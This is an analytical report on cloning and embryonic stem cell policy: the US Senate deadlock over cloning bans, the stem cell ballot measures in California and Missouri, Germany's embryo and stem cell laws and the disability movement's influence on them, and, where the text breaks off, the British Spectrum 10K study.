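| For a total ban | Ban both | No law | Ban reproductive cloning only |
| For research cloning | Ban reproductive cloning only | No law | Ban both |

Each side could block the other's bills. Supporters of a total ban had a majority in the House and the backing of a president who could veto legislation. Supporters of research cloning had enough senators to sustain a filibuster. A bill could therefore become law only if both sides preferred it to no law.

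Both sides wanted reproductive cloning to be illegal, but each preferred no law to the other's bill. Supporters of cloning research would block Weldon's bill, which banned all human cloning, and supporters of a total ban would block Hatch's, which banned only reproductive cloning. Congress therefore passed no ban, although that was neither side's first choice. The narrower ban could have passed if supporters of a total ban had preferred it to no law.

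The bills and public statements document each side's first choice and show that the research side preferred no law to a total ban. Gulden, testifying for the coalition, opposed any legislation that would ban research cloning. *Case Overview, Human Cloning* describes the research side as "more content with the status quo" than its opponents.

The research side endorsed the narrower ban, which Hatch called "the very least we should do", but it is less certain how much that side wanted it. Johnson reported that the biotechnology industry and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility specialists, thought new legislation unnecessary and preferred to rely on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already claimed authority over attempts to clone a person.

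*Case Overview, Human Cloning* records that Bush promised to veto any bill that permitted some kind of cloning. His promise is the best evidence that supporters of a total ban preferred no law to the narrower ban, but it is an inference that the rest of his allies shared this preference. The 2003 House votes can't confirm it because members were never asked to choose between the narrower ban and no law. They voted first on whether to replace the total ban with the narrower one, and then on whether to pass the total ban.

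Still, the inference is reasonable. Under Hatch's bill, nobody could have placed a cloned embryo in a womb or grown it past 14 days, so laboratories would have had to destroy or freeze every one they made. Someone who believed that embryos were people might well have thought such a law worse than none. There was probably a tactical reason too, since the ban on research would have been harder to pass without the popular ban on cloning babies.

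Senators were less neatly divided than the model assumes, and some were undecided. But the same split also arose at the UN, where the General Assembly failed to agree on a treaty against reproductive cloning because some countries insisted on including research cloning, according to *International Policy Failures*. The Center for Genetics and Society blamed the American failure on the abortion dispute and the strength of the biotechnology lobby. Both surely contributed, but the UN failure suggests that combining the two kinds of cloning in one measure was also a large part of the problem.

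The patient coalition probably didn't create the deadlock. A similar deadlock had already stopped legislation in 1998, when, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, the only visible lobbying came from industry, researchers, anti-abortion groups and religious conservatives. More plausibly, patients helped to maintain it in 2002, when the president and the House supported the total ban. Senator Zell Miller, a Georgia Democrat, said he supported research cloning because his son had diabetes and his late mother had had Alzheimer's. Hatch also cited the patients he had met. Such senators mattered because each bill was a few votes short of a majority. But the total ban would have needed 60 votes to overcome determined opposition, so a few more senators wouldn't have been enough.

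### Why a moratorium didn't break the deadlock

One possible compromise was to ban reproductive cloning permanently and research cloning temporarily. In March 2002, the Center for Genetics and Society proposed this to senators in its *Open Letter to US Senate on Human Cloning* (2002), which had about 100 signers. The signers included the heads of Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace USA, the feminist health writer Judy Norsigian, and Sheila Jasanoff, later co-author of *Borderlands of Life*. They argued that embryonic stem cell research did not yet need cloned embryos, and that a moratorium would give scientists time to look for alternatives and the government time to write rules. The letter did not specify how long the moratorium should last.

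In July 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics, a group of advisers Bush had appointed, unanimously opposed reproductive cloning and voted 10 to 7 for a four-year moratorium on research cloning. The moratorium would cover private companies as well as universities, and it would end automatically unless Congress acted. The council's report, *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), argued that supporters of the research would have little reason to help design regulations if they could carry on without them. During the four years, animal experiments might show whether cloned embryos offered anything that other cells did not.

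The seven members in the minority wanted research to proceed under regulation. In a statement published by the President's Council on Bioethics, one of them called it "logically flawed" to halt research while waiting for more information. Some of the most promising work involved growing human tissue with known genetic mutations to study disease and test drugs. Researchers could learn something about rejection from animal experiments, as they had from the mouse study Kelly cited, but those experiments couldn't replace the work with human tissue.

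The majority in the 10 to 7 vote was also divided. On research cloning by itself, seven members wanted to permit it with regulation, seven wanted to ban it, and only three preferred a moratorium, so most of the votes for a temporary halt came from members who would have chosen a permanent ban. At a meeting in June, nine members, apparently a majority, had supported research with regulation, but two of them then switched to the moratorium. Johnson reported that both still had no ethical objection to the research and wanted more time for discussion.

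The halt appealed to some supporters of a total ban. Brownback had earlier pressed for a six-month moratorium, according to Agres's *Cloning Controversy Re-emerges in US*. In June 2002 he said he would consider a two-year moratorium if he lacked the votes for a permanent ban, PBS (2002) reported. Other opponents of cloning were less keen. In Christianity Today's *President's Council on Bioethics recommends a partial ban, disappointing some conservatives*, an analyst at Focus on the Family, a Christian group, called the council's proposal "only a stopgap measure". The White House said the report would not change Bush's mind.

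Supporters of cloning research rejected a two-year moratorium. In *BIO's response to a two-year moratorium on cloning*, a letter to Hatch, Feldbaum wrote that Congress finds it hard to lift a ban once it has passed one, and that a moratorium was "simply a tactical means to achieve an outright ban". He also warned that a halt would stigmatise the research and send it abroad. Hatch told the March 2003 hearing that nobody could impose a moratorium on patients' suffering.

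The moratorium's automatic end date partly addressed Feldbaum's objection, since the research would become legal again if Congress did nothing. But he had good reason to be suspicious, because seven of the ten council members who voted for the moratorium wanted a permanent ban. The council had described the moratorium as a partial step in the right direction for people who opposed the research.

The moratorium also offered the research side very little. Privately funded research cloning was already legal, and supporters would have had to give it up for four years in return for a ban on something they had no plans to do. In the model, they would have preferred no law to the compromise and blocked it. A deal that gave them something they lacked, such as federal funding for newer stem cell lines, might have interested them more, but most of the anti-abortion side would have rejected it.

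### How often lobbying changes policy

Congress often passes no law even when there is no dispute about embryos. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues that interest groups were lobbying the federal government on. They chose the issues by sampling lobbying reports and asking lobbyists what they had worked on most recently, which avoided the usual problem of studying only famous fights or bills that reached a vote. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and tracked each issue for about four years.

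Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. Of the 40 issues where it did change, 27 saw significant changes and 13 saw modest ones. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 percent of the issues where the sides could be compared, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47 percent. Overall, resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

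Lobbying may still be useful. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that a well-funded campaign tends to attract well-funded opponents, so the two sides' efforts may cancel out. Rich and poor groups also often work on the same side, as companies and patient charities did over cloning. Existing policy may already favour whoever won earlier fights.

On 22 of the issues, people who wanted change were divided into rival camps, which made change less likely. Cloning fits that description. The president's position also mattered. Significant change followed within two years on only one of the 18 issues where the administration defended existing policy, compared with seven of the 12 where it pushed for change. Bush's opposition therefore made the narrower ban very unlikely to pass. His support should have given the total ban a better chance than most proposals, but it was not enough to get it through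 the Senate.

These findings also help explain why the patient coalition did better on cloning than on stem cell funding. Expanding the funding required a change in existing policy, and Bush vetoed the bills, whereas research cloning would stay legal if Congress did nothing. The coalition's success on cloning is therefore weak evidence that it had much power over Congress.

### Federal law since the deadlock

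Russo reports in *Stem cell research climate* that speakers at a BIO conference, held while the Weldon bill was stalled, said the deadlock had left the United States a workable place for research cloning. Federal money was unavailable, however, because the Dickey-Wicker budget clause also covers cloned embryos.

The FDA told researchers in 2001 that nobody could try to clone a person without its permission. Some legal scholars doubted that the agency had this power, because its claim depended on treating a cloned embryo as a drug. The FDA is also limited to considering safety and effectiveness. If cloning ever became safe, the agency would have no obvious basis for refusing permission on moral grounds.

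The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* found that no federal law prohibited human cloning, though some states had passed laws banning or permitting different kinds. Congress does not appear to have passed a ban since. In 2009 and 2010 Democrats held the presidency and large majorities in both houses, so a ban on reproductive cloning alone could probably have passed. Congress passed none, which suggests that supporters of research cloning had never wanted the narrower ban very much.

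## Stem cell ballot measures in California and Missouri

President Bush's 2001 policy left states free to pay for research on newer embryonic stem cell lines. Patient groups that could not overcome Bush's opposition in Washington could turn to voters in some states. According to Ballotpedia's *Missouri Amendment 2, Stem Cell Research Initiative (2006)*, 18 states let citizens propose amendments to the state constitution. If campaigners collect enough signatures, the proposal goes on the ballot even if the legislature opposes it.

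California's legislature passed a law allowing stem cell research in 2002 and another creating a registry of embryos for scientists in 2003, but it provided no money. Robert Klein, who had a son with diabetes and sat on the board of the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation, led an initiative to fund the research. The initiative became Proposition 71 on the November 2004 ballot.

### What Proposition 71 set up

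The measure let the state borrow $3 billion by selling bonds, at an average of about $295 million a year for ten years. A new agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), would distribute the money, giving priority to stem cell research that the federal government was unlikely to fund. The measure also amended the state constitution to include a right to conduct stem cell research, according to the official wording in the California State Controller's Office's *Text of Proposed Laws*. The right covered cells from both cloned and surplus embryos, so California protected research cloning while Congress was still deadlocked over it.

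CIRM could not fund reproductive cloning. Supporters gave up nothing by agreeing to this, since state law already prohibited it, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2004), the legislature's budget adviser. CIRM also had to forbid payments to research donors, including women who gave eggs, though it could let researchers cover donors' expenses. Scientists would initially have 8 to 12 days after an embryo's first division to take cells from it.

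Representatives of disease groups got ten of the 29 seats on CIRM's board, and they could vote on grants for research into their own diseases. The chair had to have a record of successful stem cell advocacy, and Klein got the job. Legislators could not spend CIRM's money on anything else, and for the first few years they could not amend the agency's rules. After that, they would need a 70 percent vote in both houses.

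Klein's side raised almost $25 million, 37 times as much as its opponents, according to Varone, Ingold and Jourdain's *Defending the status quo across venues and coalitions* (2016). They counted 48 organisations in the ballot campaign. Of these, 21 were businesses, universities or professional bodies, and 14 were public interest groups, a category that included the big disease charities. Californians approved Proposition 71 by 59 percent to 41 on the day Bush won re-election, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 71 (2004)*.

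### Eggs and debt

Some opponents of Proposition 71 supported abortion rights. The Center for Genetics and Society, which had lobbied for a moratorium on research cloning in 2002, argued on its campaign website that the measure promoted research cloning with "no meaningful oversight and control". It also thought the promised cures were hard to evaluate because the research was at an early stage. In October 2004 it publicised a press conference by other opponents who favoured abortion rights.

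Women's health advocates were especially worried about how researchers would obtain eggs. Each attempt at research cloning uses at least one egg, and a woman who provides eggs must take hormones and then have a minor operation, with some risk and no medical benefit to herself. Payment might persuade women who needed the money to take that risk. Proposition 71 addressed this concern by banning payment, but the ban did not make the procedure safer.

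These critics got some further rules. In 2006 CIRM adopted medical and ethical standards for the research it funded. The same year the legislature passed SB 1260, which barred researchers outside the agency from paying women more than their direct expenses for eggs and required regular reports on embryonic stem cell research. But SB 1260 also helped supporters of the research by making the 2002 law that allowed it permanent.

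Fiscal critics objected to the borrowing. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that repaying $3 billion over 30 years would cost about $6 billion with interest, and said the state's income from royalties was unknown. Klein argued that better treatments would more than cover the cost. Magill's *Stumping for stem cells* reports his calculation that a 2 percent saving on treating six diseases would bring a 200 percent payback. This assumed that the research would produce those treatments. Much of any saving would also have gone to insurers, employers and the federal government, while California alone owed the debt.

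Two taxpayer groups sued in 2005, arguing that the state constitution did not allow a body outside the state's exclusive control to hand out public money. The California Family Bioethics Council also sued, claiming that the true scope and cost of Proposition 71 had been hidden from voters. A trial court rejected both cases in 2006, and an appeals court did the same in 2007. CIRM later wrote detailed rules for sharing revenue with the state, but the state was already due a share under Proposition 71. The fiscal critics never changed the amount borrowed or who controlled the money.

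### What a study of California's lobbying found

Varone and colleagues asked whether groups did better if they joined more alliances or lobbied in more places. They identified 11 binding decisions on embryonic stem cell research between 2002 and 2009: three laws, two court rulings, five sets of CIRM rules and Proposition 71. They used lobbying reports, campaign donations, court briefs and letters to the agency to work out which of 152 groups had tried to influence each decision, and with whom.

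They measured success by whether a group got the outcome it wanted. They scored each group from 0 to 1 in each venue where it was active (the legislature, the agency, the courts or the ballot) and averaged the scores. For example, a group that backed Proposition 71 and got half the changes it wanted in CIRM's rules would score 0.75.

About 87 percent of the groups were active in only one venue, and more than a third worked alone. Only seven groups both belonged to several alliances and lobbied in several venues. Six were businesses or institutions such as universities and hospitals, and the seventh was the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation. Neither alliances nor extra venues had a statistically significant effect on success, but defending existing policy was significantly associated with a success score about half a point higher. This fits what Baumgartner and colleagues found in Washington.

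The result is less informative than it looks, because Varone and colleagues treated supporters of the research as defenders of existing policy in ten of the 11 decisions. One of the ten was Proposition 71, even though it created a new agency and gave it $3 billion to spend. Supporters won almost every time, so the finding is close to a restatement of which side won. Alliances could also explain little of the difference in success between groups, since a charity that gave Klein's campaign a small donation got the same outcome as one that helped to run it. Varone and colleagues acknowledged that getting a preferred outcome is not the same as influencing it. Their findings are a good reason to doubt that a long list of coalition partners guarantees success, but they don't show that Klein could have won alone.

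### Missouri's guarantee

In Missouri, state legislators wanted to outlaw research cloning, and the Missouri Coalition for Lifesaving Cures proposed a constitutional amendment to stop them. Amendment 2, on the November 2006 ballot, guaranteed that any stem cell research or treatment permitted under federal law would be legal in Missouri, but it offered scientists no money. The text, published as the Missouri Secretary of State's *2006 Ballot Measure*, specified that research counted as permitted even if the federal government refused to fund it. Bush's funding policy therefore did not affect the guarantee, but a federal ban on research cloning would have overridden it.

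The amendment barred anyone from fertilising an egg solely for stem cell research, or taking stem cells from an embryo more than 14 days after it began to divide. Either offence carried up to ten years in prison. The amendment also banned buying or selling eggs or embryos for the research, although donors could recover reasonable costs, including lost wages. Payments that fertility clinics made to egg donors didn't count as sales, so its limits on payment were looser than California's.

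Under the amendment, cloning a human being was punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The amendment defined the crime as placing in a womb anything other than an egg fertilised by sperm. Making a cloned embryo for research was legal because it did not involve a womb, and because it used no sperm, it did not break the rule against fertilising eggs for research.

### The word "cloning"

Voters read in the ballot summary that the amendment would "ban human cloning or attempted cloning". Opponents sued, arguing that making a cloned embryo is human cloning, whatever the scientist does with it afterwards. They wanted the summary to state that the measure banned cloning to produce children but allowed it for research. Supporters replied that only a born child would be a human clone, and that a blastocyst in a dish was not yet an embryo.

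In March 2006 the court ruled for the supporters in *Missourians Against Human Cloning v. Carnahan*. Two of the three judges held that the summary was fair because it matched the amendment's own definition, and that voters should choose between definitions. The third, Judge Smart, thought the phrase would mislead people who opposed all cloning. He would have put "reproductive" before it on the ballot.

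Smart had the better solution. Supporters of the research had themselves called it therapeutic cloning for years, so a voter could reasonably have expected a ban on human cloning to cover it. Adding one word would have prevented that misunderstanding without taking a side on whether the research was right.

Two years later, opponents proposed an amendment to ban research cloning too. In a summary for voters, the secretary of state wrote that it would "repeal" the existing ban on human cloning. Missourinet's *Court of Appeals issues split ruling on Cures Without Cloning initiative* (2008) reported that the appeals court replaced "repeal" with "change". By then the campaign had little time to collect signatures, and the proposal did not reach the November ballot.

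### The Michael J. Fox advertisement

The actor Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, made the best-known advertisement of the 2006 campaign. It was for Claire McCaskill, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, and it never mentioned Amendment 2. Fox rocked from side to side as he told viewers that McCaskill shared his hope for cures. He said Senator Jim Talent, her Republican opponent, had wanted to "criminalize the science". Talent had for a time supported the federal bill against all human cloning, but that bill would have left most embryonic stem cell research legal.

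The advertisement aired on 21 October during the first game of baseball's World Series, which featured a St. Louis team. Quackenbush (2011) describes what followed in *Speaking of—and as—Stigma*. Two days later, the radio host Rush Limbaugh told listeners that Fox was "either off his medication or acting", and imitated his movements. Doctors explained that such movements were typical of severe Parkinson's, and Fox said that his medication partly caused them. Limbaugh apologised, then accused Fox of letting Democrats exploit his illness. Opponents of Amendment 2 responded with a commercial with actors and athletes. According to Fox News' *Celebs Set to Air TV Ads*, they planned to show it during a game that one of the athletes, the St. Louis pitcher Jeff Suppan, was due to start.

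Quackenbush, who studies rhetoric and disability, objects that the press treated Fox as either a hero or a victim and assumed that he could persuade people only through pity. Fox had hidden his symptoms for seven years after his diagnosis because he feared being pitied. Quackenbush argues that when Fox showed his symptoms on television, he also challenged the stigma that had made him hide them. Still, the advertisement asked voters to support a search for cures, and viewers could easily have felt only pity.

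McCaskill won, and Amendment 2 passed by 51.2 percent to 48.8, a margin of 50,800 votes out of more than two million. The advertisement could have made the difference with a margin that small, but so could many other things. *Missouri voters protect stem-cell research* (Elliott, 2006) reported that 90 of the state's 114 counties voted no and that the measure passed because of votes from the cities.

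The campaign for Amendment 2 cost $30 million, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Stem cell movement in Missouri suffers setbacks*. That is about $28 for every yes vote, compared with less than $4 in California. Patients appeared in public for the Missouri campaign, but most of the money came from the founders of the Stowers Institute for Medical Research in Kansas City, which wanted to do the research.

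### What Missouri's legislators did next

Opponents in the legislature tried to put the question back on the ballot, but by March 2007 their proposals had stalled in committee. They had more success with the budget. Legislators removed money for several life science projects, including a $150 million research centre at the University of Missouri. They also barred a state research fund from supporting any work on human health, leaving only projects on plants and animals, as Big Think's *In Missouri, More Political Trouble Over Stem Cell* reported.

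The campaign had expected something like this. Amendment 2 forbade officials to cut an institution's other funding to discourage stem cell research. But it didn't require the state to fund medical research, and excluding the whole field avoided singling out the institutions that worked with embryos.

In June 2007 the Stowers Institute suspended a $300 million expansion, citing the continuing controversy. It also moved about $850 million of its endowment to a corporation in Delaware, according to the Associated Press' *Stowers puts expansion plans on hold but buys more land*. Kevin Eggan, a Harvard scientist who had considered moving his laboratory to Missouri, decided against it because he feared his work could still become illegal there. The guarantee had some effect, since Stowers scientists began working with human embryonic stem cells in 2007, but the institute struggled to recruit more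 people for this work.

### California's renewal and results

CIRM ran out of money for new projects in 2019. In November 2020 Californians approved another $5.5 billion through Proposition 14, by 51.1 percent to 48.9, according to Ballotpedia's *California Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)*. The margin had shrunk from 18 points to two. One likely reason is that Obama had removed Bush's cut-off date in 2009, so supporters could no longer argue that California had to fund research the federal government would not. Voters also had 16 years of results to judge, and the promised cures for common diseases had not arrived.

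By June 2025 the agency had approved $4.6 billion for research, training and buildings, covering more than 85 diseases, according to CIRM's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). CIRM has now supported more than 100 clinical trials, the first of which, in 2011, used embryonic stem cells. In June 2026 it approved a research budget of $662 million for the coming year, its largest yet (CIRM, 2026).

The first CIRM-funded treatment to win federal approval was approved on 27 March 2026, more than 21 years after the vote, according to CIRM's announcement that day. It treats leukocyte adhesion deficiency-I, a rare inherited disorder that leaves children unable to fight infections. Doctors correct a faulty gene in the patient's own blood-forming stem cells, so the treatment involves no embryos. The disorder was not among the dozen or so conditions that Proposition 71 had listed as ones stem cells might cure,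 which included diabetes, Parkinson's and spinal cord injuries.

Voters were led to expect much more than one approval, though that count understates what the funding achieved, because many of the trials are still running. The agency has also become more selective about which trials it funds. In September 2026 it turned down a $12 million trial of a treatment in the womb for Fanconi anaemia, another rare inherited disease, although reviewers had scored it 90 out of 100. Jensen (2026), in *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency*, quotes the staff's explanation that compelling science was not necessarily enough.

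Since NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines in January 2026, a California scientist who creates one can't use federal money to study it, but can still apply for state funding from the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM).

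## Disability groups that argued for limits: German embryo law and a British autism study

Germany's disability rights movement mostly supported strict rules on embryo research, while the best-known disabled campaigners in the United States wanted looser ones. The Embryo Protection Act of 1990 (*Gesetz zum Schutz von Embryonen*, Gesetze im Internet, 1990) sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for using an embryo for anything but its own preservation. A scientist in Germany who created a new embryonic stem cell line could face that penalty.

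### Memories of Nazi medicine

The Nazi regime killed about 300,000 disabled people and forcibly sterilised about 400,000 people under a law against hereditary disease. Köbsell (2006), in *The Disability Rights Movement in Germany*, explains that some activists who started the West German movement in the late 1970s had survived that period. Others had heard remarks such as "Under Hitler you would have been gassed". Doctors were still sterilising people without proper consent, about 1,000 a year by one estimate. Most were girls and young women with cognitive disabilities. A law restricting the practice took effect only in 1992.

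The West German disability movement was confrontational. Its "Cripples' Groups" took an insult as their name and excluded non-disabled people. In January 1981, activists chained themselves to the stage at the opening of the UN Year of the Disabled, and the country's president had to give his speech in a side room.

In 1984 two activists, Udo Sierck and Nati Radtke, published *The Mafia of Benefactors*, an attack on genetic counselling. Waldschmidt (2006), in *Normalcy, Bio-Politics and Disability*, summarises their argument that modern human genetics continued Nazi racial hygiene. Both fields studied hereditary disease, and some of the same scientists had worked in both. This overlap helps explain the activists' distrust. Sierck and Radtke also argued that both fields aimed at selection, because both tried to prevent the birth of people with hereditary conditions. That claim is more open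 to dispute, since a couple who choose a test are in a very different position from someone the state sterilises by force.

Most of the German disability activists accepted a woman's right to abortion but opposed aborting a fetus because of a disability, which they saw as discrimination. That gave them a reason to distrust embryo research too. In Britain, Progress had recommended the research to MPs largely because it would lead to embryo tests that prevented handicap, but the German activists would have considered those tests harmful.

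### The activists' allies

This position let the movement work with people on both sides of the abortion dispute. The Greens, who entered the federal parliament in 1983, offered to speak for minorities, and several disability activists won seats in state parliaments. Disabled women took the argument about selection to feminists who were already criticising reproductive technology. The Catholic and main Protestant churches opposed embryo research because they believed human life had dignity from its earliest stage. In the United States, however, disabled opponents of cloning worked mainly with religious conservatives.

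In 1989, Germany's largest organisation for people with cognitive disabilities invited the Australian philosopher Peter Singer to speak on whether severely disabled newborns have a right to life. Disability groups and their allies objected so strongly to Singer's views that the organisation withdrew the invitation. The dispute showed that disabled activists and an established disability organisation could disagree sharply about what was open to discussion.

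Waldschmidt's study of the German disability movement leaves out self-help groups of people with chronic diseases and genetic impairments, because each group usually concentrates on one condition. A German with Parkinson's or diabetes had the same reasons to want stem cell research as an American did. Waldschmidt also warns that disabled Germans don't all agree. She bases her impression of widespread scepticism about genetic engineering on the writings of activists and organisations, since nobody had done a representative survey.

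Still, German patients who wanted stem cell research seem to have had no coalition as prominent as those in Washington and California. Banchoff (2008), in *Stem Cell Politics in Germany and the United States*, lists patient groups among the main American supporters of the research. For Germany, he lists scientists, some politicians and, later, some Protestant leaders.

### The bioethics convention

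In 1994 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, published a draft Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine that was meant to set minimum standards. One article allowed research on people who could not consent, even if it would not benefit them. The risk and burden had to be minimal, a legal representative had to agree, and the research had to promise some benefit to people of the same age or with the same condition. The article could apply to children, people with intellectual disabilities and people in a vegetative state.

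Critics collected more than 2.5 million signatures against the convention, Wunder (1999) said in *Biomedicine and Bioethics*, a speech to the board of an international spina bifida association. They appealed to the Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors and which requires the free consent of everyone in a medical experiment. Wunder thought the convention's articles on embryo research and genetic testing mattered much more in the long run, but said public criticism had focused on people unable to consent. The petition is therefore weak evidence of how Germans felt about embryos.

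Köbsell credits the alliance of disability groups and their supporters with stopping the German government from signing the convention. This is plausible, because expert opinion doesn't explain the refusal. DRZE's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, a page from a German bioethics centre, reports that most ethicists and legal experts consider the critics' sweeping objections mistaken. Twenty-nine countries have ratified the convention, but Germany has not. Signing would not have forced Germany to loosen its embryo law, since the convention lets countries keep stricter rules.

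### The Embryo Protection Act

After West Germany's first IVF baby was born in 1982, the government asked a working group chaired by Ernst Benda, a former president of the Constitutional Court, to propose legislation. In November 1985 the group recommended making it a crime to create embryos for research, but it would have allowed some experiments on surplus embryos.

Most Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens went further and supported a complete ban. Only the Free Democrats, a small liberal party, wanted to allow some research. Banchoff thinks the Nazi past gave the other parties a shared way of seeing the issue. In November 1989 the Catholic bishops and the main Protestant church issued their first joint policy declaration, in which they opposed "even the smallest step" towards research that destroys embryos.

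The Act took effect in 1991 and covers both private and public laboratories. It also prohibits cloning and creating human-animal hybrids, issues that divided Congress and the House of Commons years later. Doctors may not fertilise more eggs in a round of IVF than they plan to transfer, which limits the number of surplus embryos.

Scientists have complained about the Act ever since. A woman can have an abortion without punishment under certain conditions, and a clinic may discard an unused embryo, but a researcher may not study that embryo first.

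### A cut-off date for imported cells

The Act did not cover stem cells that scientists abroad had already taken from embryos. In 2001 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public research funder, delayed ruling on an application to work with imported cells until parliament decided the issue. A parliamentary commission opposed all such research. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, a Social Democrat who wanted looser rules, had appointed a rival National Ethics Council, and most of its members supported imports.

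When the Bundestag, the federal parliament, debated imports of embryonic stem cells in January 2002, the largest group of deputies at first wanted to ban them entirely. In a second round of voting, a compromise won by 340 to 265. It allowed scientists to import only cell lines that already existed on 1 January 2002.

The resulting Stem Cell Act, published as Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Stammzellgesetz* (2002), starts with a ban on importing or using embryonic stem cells and then sets out an exception for research. The lines must come from surplus IVF embryos whose donors received no payment. A scientist also has to show that:

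- the research has an important aim;
- work with animals or animal cells has already gone as far as it can;
- only embryonic stem cells are likely to answer the question.

The Robert Koch Institute, a federal health agency, decides on each application after hearing from an ethics commission. Anyone who imports or uses the cells without permission risks up to three years in prison.

Bush had chosen a cut-off date less than six months earlier for much the same reason, but the German date also applied to privately funded scientists. The Catholic bishops still objected that importing the cells "countenanced the killing of embryos".

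Under one condition, which is close to the disability movement's concerns, a stem cell line does not qualify if there are signs that the parents or doctors rejected the embryo because of its own characteristics. This excludes lines from embryos that failed a genetic test, whereas the American register includes many such lines. However, the ethics commission has no places reserved for disabled people. Its nine members come from biology, medicine, ethics and theology.

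### Moving the date

German scientists soon complained that the permitted lines were few and generally poor. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reported that Germans in a European project stayed away from partner laboratories that used newer lines because they feared prosecution when they got home.

In 2006 the DFG called for an end to the import restrictions but did not ask for permission to create new stem cell lines in Germany. Some Christian politicians and clergy were changing their minds too. Chancellor Angela Merkel and her research minister, Annette Schavan, both Christian Democrats, supported a later cutoff date, as did Wolfgang Huber, head of the main Protestant church. They presented the change as a one-time adjustment, but an expert named Kollek argued in a statement to the Bundestag that any change to the date would alter the substance of the 2002 compromise.

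In April 2008, 346 Bundestag deputies voted to move the cutoff date for imported stem cell lines to 1 May 2007, where it has remained. Only 118 supported a ban on all research with embryonic stem cells. The amendment, the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Stammzellgesetzes*, also limited the penalties to importing cells or using them inside Germany, which addressed the fear of prosecution for work abroad. Maria Böhmer, a Christian Democrat who opposed the change, had asked whether it would lead to a "dam break" in the protection of embryos.

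Scientists are now pressing for reform again. The *23. Tätigkeitsbericht der Zentralen Ethik-Kommission für Stammzellenforschung* (2026), the ethics commission's annual report, calls the cutoff date a serious obstacle to research. Yet the commission accepts that most German projects can manage with old cell lines, often two from 1998, and it supported all 11 applications it considered in 2025. The date hinders particular projects, such as a German-Israeli collaboration that could not use modified cells from a line published in 2010.

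Germany's rule limiting the cells to research may eventually matter more to patients than the date. Scientists at the Technical University of Munich have used one of the 1998 lines to make insulin-producing cells for people with type 1 diabetes, and they have permission to test them in animals. If the treatment works, the present law will prevent anyone from manufacturing it from embryonic stem cells in Germany.

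The commission also argues that the date no longer protects any embryos. Scientists in other countries made hundreds of lines after both German dates. The number of new lines published worldwide then fell from 726 in 2006–2010 to 72 in 2021–2025, because most researchers are content with the lines they have. If so, ending the restriction would probably lead to the destruction of very few embryos. This is a good response to the worry about German demand, but not to the objection that the cells shouldn't be used at all.

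In May 2026 the Allianz der Wissenschaftsorganisationen, an alliance of Germany's main science organisations, sent parliament and the research ministry a seven-page case for loosening the Stem Cell Act. Its entry in the lobbying register, *Modernisierung der Regelungen für embryonale Stammzellforschung* (2026), lists science, research and technology as the only field of interest affected. The entry describes the disadvantages for researchers and does not mention patients.

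The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, recommended in 2021 that the country change the Embryo Protection Act to allow embryo research with important aims. Isabelle Bartram, who works for a Berlin group that campaigns on genetic technology, defends the ban in Biopolitical Times' *Germline Editing* (2024) without relying on the moral status of the embryo. She fears that clinics supplying embryos to laboratories would have a reason to remove more eggs than a woman's treatment required, and that poorer women might provide eggs to pay for their own IVF.

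### Disability groups, churches and the constitution

There is little evidence that disability groups caused the embryo laws. Waldschmidt writes that West Germans were hardly willing even to listen to disabled people in the 1980s, when the Embryo Protection Act was taking shape. In Köbsell's history, the movement gets credit for the cancelled Singer lecture and the unsigned convention, but not for the Act. Köbsell had been writing about eugenics and disability since the 1980s and would have had good reason to mention a victory of that size. Banchoff attributes the Act to the parties and the churches.

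The constitution made a ban easier to defend. Its first article declares human dignity inviolable, and in 1975 the Constitutional Court relied on that principle to strike down a law allowing early abortion. This fits the constitutional explanation that Jasanoff and Metzler favour. But the constitution alone didn't settle the matter, because by 2008 the court had never decided whether the article protects an embryo before implantation. Benda's group would have allowed some research on surplus embryos, and the parties chose a stricter ban than Benda, a former president of the court, had advised.

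The churches probably made that choice easier, especially for Christian Democrats. The churches' influence was limited, since the Catholic bishops lost the votes on imports in 2002 and 2008. By 2008 the Protestants had divided, so a Christian Democrat could support the later date with a bishop's approval. It is hard to know how much this mattered, because the same scientific advances may have persuaded both the clergy and the deputies.

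The disability movement had always objected most strongly to selection, so the law on embryo testing is a better measure of its power than the law on stem cells. The movement did not prevent the Bundestag from legalising testing in 2011 for couples at high risk of passing on a serious inherited disease. *Once Set in Stone?* (2026), a working paper, examines whether arguments from the 2002 stem cell debate shaped that law.

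Disabled people's history seems to have influenced the German laws more than their organisations did. Politicians from most parties already had Nazi crimes in mind when they wrote the ban. The organisations have a much better claim to have changed policy on the convention, where the dispute was about using people in research without their consent.

### Spectrum 10K

In Britain, autistic people helped stop a study that already had ethical approval. Simon Baron-Cohen, director of the Autism Research Centre at the University of Cambridge, launched the study, Spectrum 10K, in late August 2021 with the Wellcome Sanger Institute (a genetics laboratory) and the University of California, Los Angeles. The Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity, paid for the study, which Scientific American reported would cost £3 million.

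The team planned to collect DNA from 10,000 autistic people and their relatives. The Health Research Authority, which oversees the ethical review of health research in England, describes the aim on its page *Spectrum 10K* (2021) as investigating genetic and environmental contributions to autism and related health conditions to better understand wellbeing. The study's formal title, "Common Variant Genetics of Autism and Autistic Traits", did not mention wellbeing. Such research compares the DNA of thousands of people to find small differences that are slightly more common in those with a trait. Each difference usually has a tiny effect, but scientists can combine many of them into a score for a person or, in principle, an embryo.

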